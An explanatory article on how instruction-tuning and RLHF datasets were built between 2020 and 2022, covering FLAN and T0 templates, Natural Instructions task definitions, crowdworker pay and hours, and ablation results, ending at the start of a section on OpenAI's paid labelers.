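# The human labor and cost of building instruction and demonstration datasets, 2020–2022

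## What an instruction-following model is trained on

An instruction-following language model carries out requests made in plain words, such as "summarize this email". ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best-known early example. Developers build such a model in two stages. They first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which produces a base model. They then train the base model further on a much smaller body of material that people made for the purpose: instructions with good responses, and judgments about which of several responses is best.

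Between 2020 and 2022, most of this human-made material took one of three forms. Some academic groups turned existing datasets into instructions using sentence templates with blanks. Others gathered full written descriptions of tasks from researchers and volunteers. OpenAI paid contractors to write answers and rank them. A large base model existed in 2020, but ChatGPT came more than two years later. The human-made data may explain part of that delay, because it took labor, money and time to produce, and because OpenAI's version depended on requests people had typed into a working product. Other possible explanations are ideas, computing power and company priorities.

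### What a base model does with an instruction

A base model has learned only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It treats the prompt, the text a person gives it, as the opening of a document to continue.

In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. That June, OpenAI (2020) opened an API, a service that let other people's software send text to the model and get text back. The announcement described the output as a completion "attempting to match the pattern you gave it". Users "programmed" GPT-3 by putting a few worked examples in the prompt.

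GPT-3 often failed to follow a bare instruction. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explained that GPT-3 had been trained to predict the next word of internet text, not to perform a task for somebody. In one example from the post, OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and it wrote four more instructions of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. That is a reasonable guess at how a web page containing the line would continue, since the page could easily be a list of exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same account in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model was guessing how the text would go on "a random webpage".

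Base models released much later still behave this way. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output began with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the further training, produced Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. The most likely continuation can even be a wrong answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks print common mistakes to explain them, so a base model may follow the word "Answer:" with an incorrect option and an explanation of the mistake.

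Base models sometimes follow instructions, and the reason affects how much human data the second stage needs. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) notes that ordinary web text contains many tasks, such as questions and answers in forum threads and on trivia sites. A model that learns to predict such pages picks up some ability to do the tasks, but only if it is large, and its success varies with the wording of the prompt. For *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt (2024) trained models on responses alone, without the instructions. The models still followed instructions, which suggests that the base model had already learned how instructions relate to responses. OpenAI similarly wrote in 2022 that further training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. That training used less than 2% of the computing power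 and data of the first stage.

Hewitt's result may not fully apply to models from 2020. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of developers now mix instruction data into a late phase of pretraining. A recent base model may therefore follow instructions partly because it has already seen many of them, but GPT-3 had no such phase.

### Responses, comparisons and rewards

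Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, each with a correct response. Take a prompt x and a response y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

so that each token of the response becomes more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the same prediction task as before. As Chan and his co-authors describe current practice, the differences are that the data comes in pairs, that special markers show where the instruction ends and the response begins, and that only the response counts toward the loss. Since a successful answer always follows the response marker, the marker comes to signal that a successful answer is due. To check that a model has learned to follow instructions in general, researchers keep some tasks out of training and test it on those held-out tasks.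 The computing bill can be modest: Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tuned a model of 137 billion parameters in about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's AI chips.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a weakness of this kind of training when it is used for summaries. The loss does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym, and it pushes the model to imitate poor examples along with good ones. To address this, the team collected 64,832 comparisons. For each one, a labeler (a person whom a developer pays to produce such data) read a Reddit post with two summaries and picked the better summary. On a subset of the comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which is about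 as much disagreement as one would expect on a matter of taste.

People cannot judge every output that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model already tuned on summaries and changed its output to a single number, r(x, y), the score of summary y for post x. For each comparison they minimized

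loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a predicted 50% chance that a person prefers either summary. A lead of two points means about 88%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model as an automatic judge. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

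R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)].

The penalty grows as the new model drifts from the supervised one it started as, and β sets its strength. Without it, the model could start producing odd text that the reward model can't score reliably. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. OpenAI applied the method to general instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) kept the method and added conversations in which people wrote both sides.

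The InstructGPT models that customers used in 2022 were not trained with RLHF in this sense. OpenAI said in a footnote that they came from a "slightly different" method that used the same human data. According to commenters on the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the company later explained that this method was supervised training on labelers' own answers and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The first model in that line to use true RLHF appeared in the same week as ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. OpenAI therefore relied on labelers' work to make a useful commercial model well before it used reinforcement learning in the final training run.

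### One task in three forms

Suppose a colleague, Dana, emails to say that a delivery has slipped from Tuesday to Friday, that Thursday's installation must move to Monday, and that she needs everyone's agreement by noon tomorrow. The table uses invented wording to show how each kind of data might teach a model to summarize her email.

| Kind of data | What a person writes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
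| Template | Prompt: "Write a subject line for this email: [email]". Response: "[subject line]". | Every email in a dataset that already has subject lines |
| Task definition | "Read the email and write a subject line of at most eight words that gives its main point. Do not copy the greeting." Good example: "Installation moved to Monday". Bad example: "Hi everyone", because it leaves out the news. | Every email that comes with the task |
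| Demonstration | For the prompt "whats the upshot of this, do i need to do anything", the answer: "The delivery is three days late, so the installation moves to Monday. Dana needs your agreement by noon tomorrow." | This one prompt |

The template has a real counterpart. *This Email Could Save Your Life* (Zhang and Tetreault, 2019) introduced writing email subject lines as a research task, and Wei and colleagues later included its dataset among the summarization tasks used to tune their model, FLAN. A template takes very little labor per example, since one sentence turns thousands of rows into prompts and responses, but somebody must have built the dataset first. A template for subject lines also can't produce the question in the last row, because the person asking it also wants to know whether to do anything.

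Task definitions spell out more of the task. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) took its definitions from the guidance that researchers had written for online workers, including things to avoid and reasons why a bad example is bad. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) reported that instructions averaged 8 words in FLAN, 25 in the collection behind the model T0, 57 in its own dataset and 134 in the 2021 dataset from Mishra's group.

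A demonstration covers only one prompt. A labeler writes a full answer to whatever that prompt asks, even if it contains typos. OpenAI's labelers wrote demonstrations largely for prompts from the company's own customers. To make comparisons for Dana's email, a labeler would read several summaries by a model and rank them. A ranking of four summaries contains six pairwise judgments.

### The order of events

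- 2020: OpenAI published GPT-3 and in June opened the API in a private beta.
- January 2021: OpenAI deployed an early version of InstructGPT on the API, its first instruction-following model in customers' hands.
- April 2021: Mishra and colleagues released Natural Instructions, with definitions for 61 tasks.
- September 2021: Wei's group at Google published FLAN, which used templates for 62 datasets.
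- October 2021: Sanh and colleagues released T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, also built with templates.
- January 2022: OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API.
- April 2022: Wang and colleagues released Super-NaturalInstructions, with 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.

OpenAI's customers could use an instruction-following model three months before Natural Instructions and eight months before FLAN. The company already knew the method. Its June 2020 API announcement offered customers the option of improving a model with "human feedback provided by users or labelers", and the summarization paper described the whole procedure that September. The arrival of instruction-following models could reasonably be dated to January 2021, January 2022 or November 2022, and the wait may have had a different cause for each date.

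### When data is the limit

The limiting input of a result is the one that, if it alone had been available earlier, would have brought the result sooner. Inputs include ideas, computing power, a base model, data and the decision to do the work. Data was the limiting input for OpenAI's January 2021 instruction-following model if having a finished set of demonstrations and comparisons on the day the API opened would have let OpenAI give customers the model sooner. If engineers would still have needed the same seven months to get the training to work, data was not the limiting input, however much the labelers cost. Sometimes no single input is limiting, because when two necessary inputs arrive at the same time, getting only one of them earlier doesn't bring the result sooner.

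Complaints about data tend to conflate cost, time and quality. Wei's group reused old datasets because making a new one "would be resource-intensive", which could mean money or time. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls large, high-quality sets of comparisons expensive and time-consuming to collect. When Stiennon's team wrote in 2020 that data and metrics increasingly "bottlenecked" language models, their complaint was mainly about quality, since the available reference summaries were only a rough proxy for what readers want.

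Money limits a group that knows what data to collect but cannot pay for it. Lambert writes that open research groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, and that doubts about RLHF lasted longest among them. He is describing the period after ChatGPT, so his figures help show who could copy the method but are little evidence of when its inventors could have used it. If money had held back the first models, a richer developer should have been able to produce them sooner.

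Time is a separate limit because a larger budget does not always shorten the work. Each contribution to Super-NaturalInstructions typically went through four to six rounds of review over several days. A company that hires labelers has to find them, instruct them and check their answers before the data is usable. If time were the limit, even a well-funded company would take a long time to finish a dataset after starting collection.

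The remaining limit is access, because some data exists, or can exist, only inside certain organizations. OpenAI collected prompts from users of a model it had already deployed, and a university without a product had no such users. Wang's group complained that companies had released too little for outsiders to study what the supervised data contributed, and InstructGPT's data was the only one of the six resources they compared that was not public. If access was what mattered, academic groups with enough money and time would still have fallen short of OpenAI's models on ordinary users' requests.

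## Rewriting academic datasets with templates

FLAN and T0 were trained on rewritten academic datasets that already had a correct answer in every row, because thousands of crowdworkers had done most of the writing years before. Neither project collected requests from users or hired anyone to write answers.

### From a row of data to a prompt

Natural language inference is a standard task in language research. Given one sentence, the premise, a person or model decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true, might be true or must be false. Researchers call these answers entailment, neutral and contradiction. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a collection of 570,152 such pairs. One pair has the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing", the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport"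 and the label entailment.

A template for this task has a blank for the premise, a blank for the hypothesis and a list of answer words, one per label. Software copies the row's text into the blanks and looks up the answer word for its label. The table shows four prompts from the soccer row. Three use wording from the T0 and FLAN collections, and the last uses an invented template that reverses the task.

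| Template | Finished prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Suppose A soccer game with multiple males playing. Can we infer that "Some men are playing a sport."? Yes, no, or maybe? | Yes |
| T0 | Suppose it's true that A soccer game with multiple males playing. Then, is "Some men are playing a sport." always, sometimes, or never true? | Always |
| FLAN | A soccer game with multiple males playing. Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "Some men are playing a sport."? Options: Yes; It's impossible to say; No | Yes |
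| Invented | A soccer game with multiple males playing. Write a sentence that must be true if this one is. | Some men are playing a sport. |

The grammar suffers at the joins, as in "Suppose A soccer game", because the software copies the text unchanged.

For FLAN, Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates by hand for each of 62 datasets, or 620 in all. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by having the model write a movie review instead of judging one. Datasets that covered the same task still needed separate templates, since a question about a movie review does not fit a Yelp review. For each training example, a program picked one of the dataset's ten templates at random. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the team also listed the allowed answers at the end of the prompt, because a model may otherwise spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes".

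The datasets varied greatly in size, and simple pooling would have let the largest ones dominate. Wei's team used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and then sampled according to

share of dataset i = min(nᵢ, 3,000) / Σⱼ min(nⱼ, 3,000),

where nᵢ is the number of training examples in dataset i. CommitmentBank, an inference dataset, had only 200 training examples, so it received a fifteenth of SNLI's weight even though SNLI supplied 150 times as many examples. Training ran for 30,000 steps, with 8,192 tokens in each.

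To test FLAN on held-out tasks, the team sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and trained a separate model for each cluster they tested. For the inference test, they trained the model without any of the seven inference datasets. They also left out the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar to inference. With its best templates, FLAN outscored GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in the prompt.

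### The people who wrote the templates

Four of FLAN's nine authors set up its tasks. The T0 templates came out of BigScience, a year-long open research project that began at Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models. After an open call to researchers, 36 people at 24 institutions in 8 countries wrote 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. Anyone whose templates for at least three datasets passed review became a co-author of the T0 paper.

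*PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) describes the program contributors used, with SNLI as the example. A contributor reads about the dataset and browses its rows, then types a template and sees at once how it looks when filled in. The contributor also records details such as the valid answers and writes several more versions. Other contributors then review the result, as programmers review one another's code. Writing a template is closer to programming than to labeling, because a mistake in a template affects every row.

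Sanh, Webson and colleagues wanted templates that any fluent English speaker could understand without knowing the task, and they encouraged creative wording. They removed templates that required counting or numbered positions. The PromptSource guidelines suggested five to ten templates per dataset and banned computer code. The response could contain only the answer, without an opening such as "The answer is". Contributors also learned to list the valid answers in some of their templates, because early experiments had gone worse without them.

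T0 used only a small part of this collection. The main model trained on 39 datasets with an average of 8.03 templates each, or about 313 in total. The other templates covered datasets kept for testing, for versions of T0 trained on more datasets, or for later research. A cloud program donated the computing time on Google's AI chips. All training, including trial runs, took about 270 hours on a 512-core machine, and a single run took 27 hours. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, with about a sixteenth of the parameters.

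### The labor inside the source datasets

A template adds about a dozen words to each example in an existing dataset. People other than the template writers wrote the rest, and no budget for FLAN or T0 includes the cost of their work.

About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, contributed to SNLI. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The original captions came from an earlier crowdsourcing project, so SNLI also relied on the labor of that project's workers. Bowman and colleagues then sent about 57,000 of the pairs to four more workers each, adding nearly 228,000 judgments. They limited this checking to about 30 trusted workers after catching some people guessing at random.

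*Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports payments of $0.30 for each hypothesis based on a Wikipedia sentence and $0.40 for each one based on news, rates intended to reach $15 an hour. At those rates, replacing SNLI's hypotheses would cost roughly $171,000 to $228,000 and take 11,400 to 15,200 hours. The original cost was probably lower, since photo captions are easier material than news. Workers produced MultiNLI, another of FLAN's inference datasets, in largely the same way as SNLI, according to *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017).

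The cost of SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, is easier to estimate. *SQuAD* (2016) states that workers earned $9 an hour and were asked to spend four minutes on each paragraph, writing and answering up to five questions. Course slides from the University of Illinois list 23,215 paragraphs. If workers kept to the four-minute target, this work took about 1,550 hours and cost $13,900, or 14 cents a question. The total excludes platform fees and the extra answers, at about six cents each, that workers gave to questions set aside for testing.

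Those extra answers assumed a pace of 24 seconds per question. When researchers repeated the collection for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), they allowed a minute and raised the pay to $9.60 for inflation. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0 and added questions that the passage cannot answer, also allowed a minute. It reports an average of 4.8 answers for each test and development question, collected at $10.50 an hour. For the 11,873 development questions alone, that is about 950 hours and $10,000. Carefully checking a small part of a dataset can therefore cost nearly as much as writing the entire original dataset.

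These totals overstate what FLAN needed. FLAN used no more than 30,000 examples per dataset, so it drew on at most 5% of SNLI's training pairs. Replacing those pairs would cost roughly $9,000 to $12,000 at the 2020 rates. Other datasets used work that people had done for their own reasons. For instance, trivia enthusiasts wrote the questions and answers in TriviaQA.

Rewriting a dataset with templates preserves its mistakes. Among the SNLI pairs with five judgments, the original writer's label differed from the majority 6.8% of the time, and another 2% had no majority. Around 90% of the pairs have only the writer's label. If the same rates hold for them, about one in eleven of the resulting responses is an answer that a majority of five judges would not have chosen, and nothing in the finished prompt marks it as doubtful. Translation data can be worse. In an English-to-German example that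 Wei's team printed to illustrate FLAN's data, the English sentence is about the town of Nordenham, but the German sentence given as its translation describes a 30-meter drop in the land at Loyermoor.

Only about seven of FLAN's 62 datasets were published after 2019, so nearly all of the labeled data for a model like FLAN was already available for free when OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. A few researchers could have written the templates. The cost of data probably didn't delay this kind of model by more than the time it took to write them.

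### An extra template or an extra dataset

Both teams measured what their data contributed by changing one part of it and retraining. Wei and colleagues first removed the plain-language instructions, and scores fell sharply. FLAN averaged 55.2 points across four kinds of held-out task, compared with 46.6 for a version trained with only the name of the task and dataset before each input, and 37.3 for a version trained on bare inputs and outputs.

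The team had written ten templates per dataset to keep the model from overfitting to any one of them, but the extra templates made very little difference. With one dataset per cluster, ten templates were hardly better than one, and with four datasets per cluster the difference disappeared. Going from one dataset per cluster to four improved performance by almost 10%. Scores on held-out tasks also rose with each new cluster except sentiment analysis, and they were still rising when the team had added all seven.

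Sanh, Webson and colleagues reached a different conclusion about templates. They trained versions of T0 with different numbers of templates per dataset and found that more templates "consistently" improved results. The table averages the median scores they published for 11 held-out datasets. The last column leaves out CommitmentBank because its test has only 56 questions and its score changed far more than most of the others.

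| Templates per dataset | Average score, 11 datasets | Average without CommitmentBank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training on prompts) | 43.2 | 44.2 |
| 1 | 57.3 | 57.9 |
| 5.7 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| 8.03 | 62.5 | 60.9 |

Adding each dataset with its first template brought a gain of 14 points. The next seven templates brought about 5, or 3 without CommitmentBank. Some of that smaller gain may come from new tasks rather than new wording, because the step from 5.7 to 8.03 templates per dataset added reversed templates, which turn existing data into new tasks such as writing a question for a given answer. If so, the two teams disagree less than they seem to, since FLAN's experiments also favored a wider range of tasks.

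Another explanation, suggested by the T0 team, is that its templates varied more in length and style. In one, the writer claims to be a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions. T0 also had a different design from FLAN and less than a tenth as many parameters. Wei's team suspected that very large models do not easily overfit to a single task. Neither team ran an experiment that would decide between these explanations.

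Extra templates may still make a model less sensitive to how prompts are worded. Sanh's team gave GPT-3 ten wordings of one inference test, and its median score was 53%, close to guessing, while T0's was 81%. As the team added templates, the gap in scores between good and bad wordings shrank on most datasets but not all.

The evidence that adding datasets helps is less consistent for T0 than for FLAN. The team compared models trained on 39, 49 and 55 datasets and reported that median scores on all five inference tests rose at each step. The scores in the paper's appendix only partly support this. On one test, the median fell from 81.2 to 65.0 with the first ten extra datasets, then rose to 84.8 with the next six. The average scores across the five tests were 57.3, 52.9 and 61.9, in order of collection size. The largest collection did best, but adding a particular batch of datasets can apparently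 lower scores. The added datasets also came from well-known benchmarks, so they were not a random selection.

Together, the experiments suggest that most of the value came from the variety of datasets. A researcher who already had a few templates for a dataset could write another with little effort, but would gain more from adding a new kind of task, which required someone to have built another dataset.

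### What templates leave out

A researcher using a template can only ask for something the row already contains. Most of these datasets began as tests of language ability, and tests are easiest to score when the answer is a choice from a list or a short phrase. Only three of FLAN's twelve clusters consist mainly of writing: translation, summarization and turning structured data into sentences. Nobody had built a large academic dataset of people asking for help with a difficult email, because such requests have no single correct answer to compare a response with.

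The responses are also short. Both teams cut them off at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and limited prompts to 1,024 tokens, which is less than the average article in most summarization datasets. The same response limit applies to reversed templates, though these produce somewhat longer answers, such as a whole movie review. Wei's team got FLAN's published story about a carrot by setting a minimum length, generating sixteen versions and keeping the one with the highest probability under the model.

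Gaps in the training tasks may explain some of these models' odd failures. When asked to answer a question in Danish, FLAN translated the question into Danish instead. It also could not reliably return the second word of a sentence. T0++, the version of T0 trained on the most datasets, answered "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism. A labeler answering either question would probably have added a sentence of explanation, but the T0 team's rules allowed only the answer in the response.

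Wei's team acknowledged that FLAN's instructions were typically a single sentence, far shorter than the directions that crowdworkers receive. The crowdworkers who wrote SNLI had three instructions, each with an example and one with a note on why the example was right. They also had a page of frequently asked questions that grew as problems came up. A template that reduced the task to "Can we infer that" left out all of this guidance.

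## Task definitions taken from crowdsourcing projects and written by volunteers

Natural Instructions turned the instruction pages that researchers had written for crowdworkers into training data. These pages contained the guidance that templates left out. An earlier version of the paper, *Natural-Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), credits the wording to "various researchers", though the final version's term, "crowdsourcing instructions", can suggest that crowdworkers wrote them. For the much larger sequel, Super-NaturalInstructions, students and other volunteers adapted existing instructions or wrote new ones.

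### Two forerunners in 2020

In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave a language model the instructions that workers had received for SNLI, SQuAD and NewsQA (a set of questions about news stories), and checked whether its output would have passed as a worker's. They had applied for access to GPT-3 in June 2020 but were still waiting in October, so they tested OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Even under lenient rules, graders accepted only 0.4% of its outputs for SNLI, 0.2% for SQuAD and 4.2% for NewsQA. In 19% of the SNLI outputs, GPT-2 wrote more instructions instead of following those in the prompt. The NewsQA instructions banned "why" questions and most "how" questions, yet 49% of the outputs contained at least one.

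Efrat and Levy did not train a model on instructions. They thought a larger model, or one trained on instructional language, might do better, but also that models might need some experience beyond text. In late 2020, academic researchers therefore had little assurance that a large collection of instructions would be worth building.

*Learning from Task Descriptions* (Weller, Lourie and colleagues, 2020) introduced ZEST, a training set with task descriptions written by crowdworkers. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote questions that could apply to any US president, dog breed or national park, such as whether a park has a waterfall that visitors can hike to. The researchers removed duplicates, which left about 100 questions in each of the three areas. Other workers then reworded the questions, changed their meaning slightly, combined them or expanded them to ask for several related facts, which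 produced 1,251 descriptions. The researchers used search engines to find about 20 passages for each description, and three workers answered the question for each passage.

Annotation for ZEST cost about $9,000 for 25,026 finished answers, or about 36 cents per answer and 12 cents for each worker's attempt. The paper gives no hourly wage. The task descriptions averaged only 12 words, so they resemble templates more than full task definitions. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on ZEST scored at least 90 out of 100 on 12% of the held-out tasks. One of the researchers reached that score on 42% of the 55 held-out tasks they tried.

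### From worker instructions to task definitions

Mishra's team contacted the creators of crowdsourced datasets, who shared the instructions they had given workers and the workers' raw submissions. Nine datasets that test reading, science or common sense supplied 58 of the 61 tasks.

Most of the instructions described a series of steps, and the team made each step a separate task. Quoref, whose workers wrote a question about a passage and then marked the answer, became two tasks. MC-TACO, a dataset about common-sense knowledge of time, became 19. Its workers had written questions, right answers and wrong answers about each of five aspects of time, which made 15 tasks, and the team added four for classifying questions. This method also produced tasks that templates written for the finished datasets tend to miss, such as judging whether a passage is too offensive to use.

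One researcher then rewrote each task to fit a fixed form, and another checked the result. The form had a title, a definition, things to avoid, points to emphasize, a one-line prompt, and good and bad examples with reasons, plus space for suggested fixes to the bad ones. In one MC-TACO task, the model must write a question about how long an event lasts. In the good example, the sentence is about Jack playing basketball after school, and the question is how long he played. In the bad example, the sentence is about somebody spending two hours on his homework, and the question is how long he did his homework. It is labeled bad because the sentence already contains the answer.

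Few of the original instructions had all these parts. The QASC instructions, for a science dataset, had no bad examples, and only Quoref's included a reason for every example. The team wrote most of the missing parts. It left out steps that static text could not reproduce, such as QASC workers consulting a search engine.

GPT-3 did much better with the rewritten instructions. Mishra and colleagues compared them with the originals on one task from each of four datasets, using ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely an output's wording matches a reference answer. GPT-3 scored between 4 and 13 with the original instructions and between 18 and 51 with the rewritten ones. The rewriting cut the average length from 2,500 tokens to 950 and isolated a single step, and the team also left the bad examples out of the rewritten prompts, so the comparison can't show which change helped most.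 It does show that GPT-3 could make little use of the instructions as researchers had originally written them.

### Hours per task

Few papers on instruction data from this period say how long the work took. Mishra and colleagues published estimates for each step.

| Step | Estimated time per task |
|---|---|
| Find a dataset and contact its creators | 20–30 minutes |
| Read the worker instructions and understand the task | 10–15 minutes |
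| Copy their content into the form | 30–45 minutes |
| Clarify the wording, cut repetition and fix errors | 2–3 hours |
| Write missing bad examples and explanations | 1–2 hours |
| Extract inputs and outputs from the raw submissions | 0.5–24 hours |
| Inspect the finished data | 0.25–2 hours |
| Total, as published | 6–34 hours |

At 6 to 34 hours each, 61 tasks would take about 370 to 2,070 hours. However, the rows add up to 4.75 to 32.5 hours, and a footnote in the paper's final version gives 5 hours as the lower end, which would reduce the minimum total to about 300 hours. The upper total is probably much too high because it assumes every task took as long as the slowest. The 19 tasks from MC-TACO, for example, probably shared much of their preparation.

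The team called extracting instances the main bottleneck. An instance is one input with its correct output. The final dataset has 193,000 instances, compared with about 620,000 in the earlier version. For the slowest tasks, extraction took nearly three-quarters of the time. For the quickest, it took half an hour, and most of the time went into editing the text. As with templates, these hours exclude the time crowdworkers had spent writing the answers.

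Even 2,070 hours is only about one person's working year, or about three months of full-time work for the four researchers on the paper. The nine source datasets had all appeared by early 2020, so a similar team could probably have built Natural Instructions before OpenAI opened its API, if it had expected the result to be useful. The cost of the labor is unlikely to explain why nobody did so.

### What the definitions added

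To see whether the instructions helped, Mishra's team trained BART, a model with 140 million parameters, on some of the tasks and tested it on others. The paper's final version reports a 19% improvement on held-out tasks, but this is a gain of 19 points, from an average ROUGE-L score of 13 without instructions to 32 with them. The gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since a model given only a passage has no indication of whether to write a question, answer one or change a word.

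The earlier version breaks the gain down by part of the form. The team trained BART on 26 tasks and tested it on the other 35. The average score was 17 without instructions, 22 with the one-line prompt, and 27 with the prompt and the definition. Adding all the other parts raised it to 28. A separate BART model trained on each test task's own data averaged 63, so definitions were a poor substitute for training on the task itself.

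GPT-3 even did worse with some of the added material. On three tasks, removing the bad examples raised its average score from 18 to 23. The team suggested that GPT-3 could copy the pattern in a good example more easily than learn from a bad one.

### 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors

The same researchers, with colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit in Seattle, then tried to build a much larger collection. According to the project's news log, in Ecosyste.ms' *A Repository of Language Instructions for NLP Tasks*, the team started in June 2021 by opening a public repository with the original 61 tasks. In September, AI2 (2021) asked for contributions in its newsletter and told readers they might "even be a co-author" of the resulting paper. In an earlier notice, *A Repository of Community-Driven Natural Instructions*, the project had provisionally offered authorship to the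 top 25 contributors or to anyone who added at least ten tasks. The log lists more than 1,500 tasks by 15 October, after about four months of collection. The paper followed six months later.

Neither notice mentioned pay. Some contributors were students at Arizona State University who added tasks for a class project. The paper has 40 authors, so more than half of the 88 contributors did not become co-authors.

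Wang and colleagues let contributors adapt existing datasets, use intermediate steps from crowdsourcing projects, or invent simple tasks such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. They encouraged contributors to reuse the original worker instructions where these existed. Software checked each submitted task for missing fields, duplicate instances and badly unbalanced answers. One or two experienced contributors then reviewed the text over several rounds, until they thought an average speaker of the language could do the task from its definition and examples.

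Crowdworkers had a small role at the end. Three of them read each English task, rated its definition and examples, tried a few instances, and suggested corrections. One of the researchers used their comments, about 3,100 sets for about 1,040 English tasks, to revise the definitions. The 576 tasks that were not purely in English did not get this check because skilled workers in other languages were hard to find.

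The team also simplified the form to make contributing easier. It merged the definition, the things to avoid and the points to emphasize into a single definition, and dropped the title and the one-line prompt, which mostly repeated the definition. On its project page, *Introduction*, AI2 says it "sacrificed schema granularity" for a larger dataset. The average number of good examples per task also fell, from 4.9 to 2.8.

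Wang and colleagues do not report how many hours contributors worked. At six hours per task, the low end of the earlier estimate, the 1,555 or so new tasks would have taken about 9,300 hours, or more than 100 hours per contributor over about four months. That seems like a lot for volunteers and students. The simpler form probably reduced the time per task. Contributors could also reuse their work, because they submitted all the tasks from one dataset together.

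Because of this reuse, the count of 1,616 tasks overstates their variety. The tasks fall into 76 types, and some are closely related. About 20 of the tasks set aside for testing come from XCOPA, a multilingual dataset in which the model identifies causes and effects.

### More tasks or more examples

Wang's team used the collection to test whether more tasks or more instances of each task would help a model generalize. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model on different numbers of tasks, up to 757, and tested it on held-out ones. Scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of tasks doubled. This trend had not leveled off at 757 tasks, but it implies that each such gain requires writing more new tasks than the last. A team with 757 tasks would need another 757 to get the same gain that a team with ten would get from ten more.

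Adding instances stopped helping at about 64 per task. The dataset averages 3,106 per task, so about 98% of them added little. Using 64 instances for each of the 757 training tasks would require only about 48,000 examples. One person could copy or write 64 short instances by hand, which suggests that the slowest step in building Natural Instructions, up to 24 hours of extraction for one task, was largely avoidable. Mishra's team could hardly have known this in 2021, but knowing it might have saved them more time than a larger budget.

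The experiments also compared prompts containing different parts of the form. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.0 with only a definition, 49.3 with only two good examples and 54.3 with both. Adding two bad examples left the score at 54.3, and adding explanations lowered it to 52.6. Models of this size gained almost nothing from the bad examples and explanations, which had taken an estimated one to two hours per task to write in the first project.

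Training on templates did not prepare a model well for full task definitions. On 119 held-out English tasks, T0 scored 32.3, barely above the 30.2 of the T5 model it started from. Tk-Instruct, a model of the same size that Wang and colleagues trained on their own collection, scored 62.0, which was also higher than InstructGPT's score. The comparison favored Tk-Instruct because its training and test prompts had the same form. The team suspected that T0 did badly because its training prompts were written in a very different style.

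Longer definitions did little to change what kind of work the models practiced. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the collection leaned toward English and short answers, and suggested that the answers were short because of the tasks available in their field. Many of the tasks were steps in building a test, such as writing a question whose answer is not stated in a given sentence. The definitions also came from people who had worked out exactly what they wanted and listed the likely mistakes, unlike Dana's colleague, who typed "whats the upshot of this" without doing either.

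## Paid contractors writing and ranking answers

A labeler who ranks two summaries of a Reddit post has no correct answer to check against, whereas a task definition usually comes with one for each instance. The researchers want a judgment they can only partly describe in writing, so they have to teach it to labelers and keep checking how well the labelers apply it. OpenAI learned to do this over several projects, and changed its methods after an early one produced unreliable labels.

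### Labels that rewarded copying

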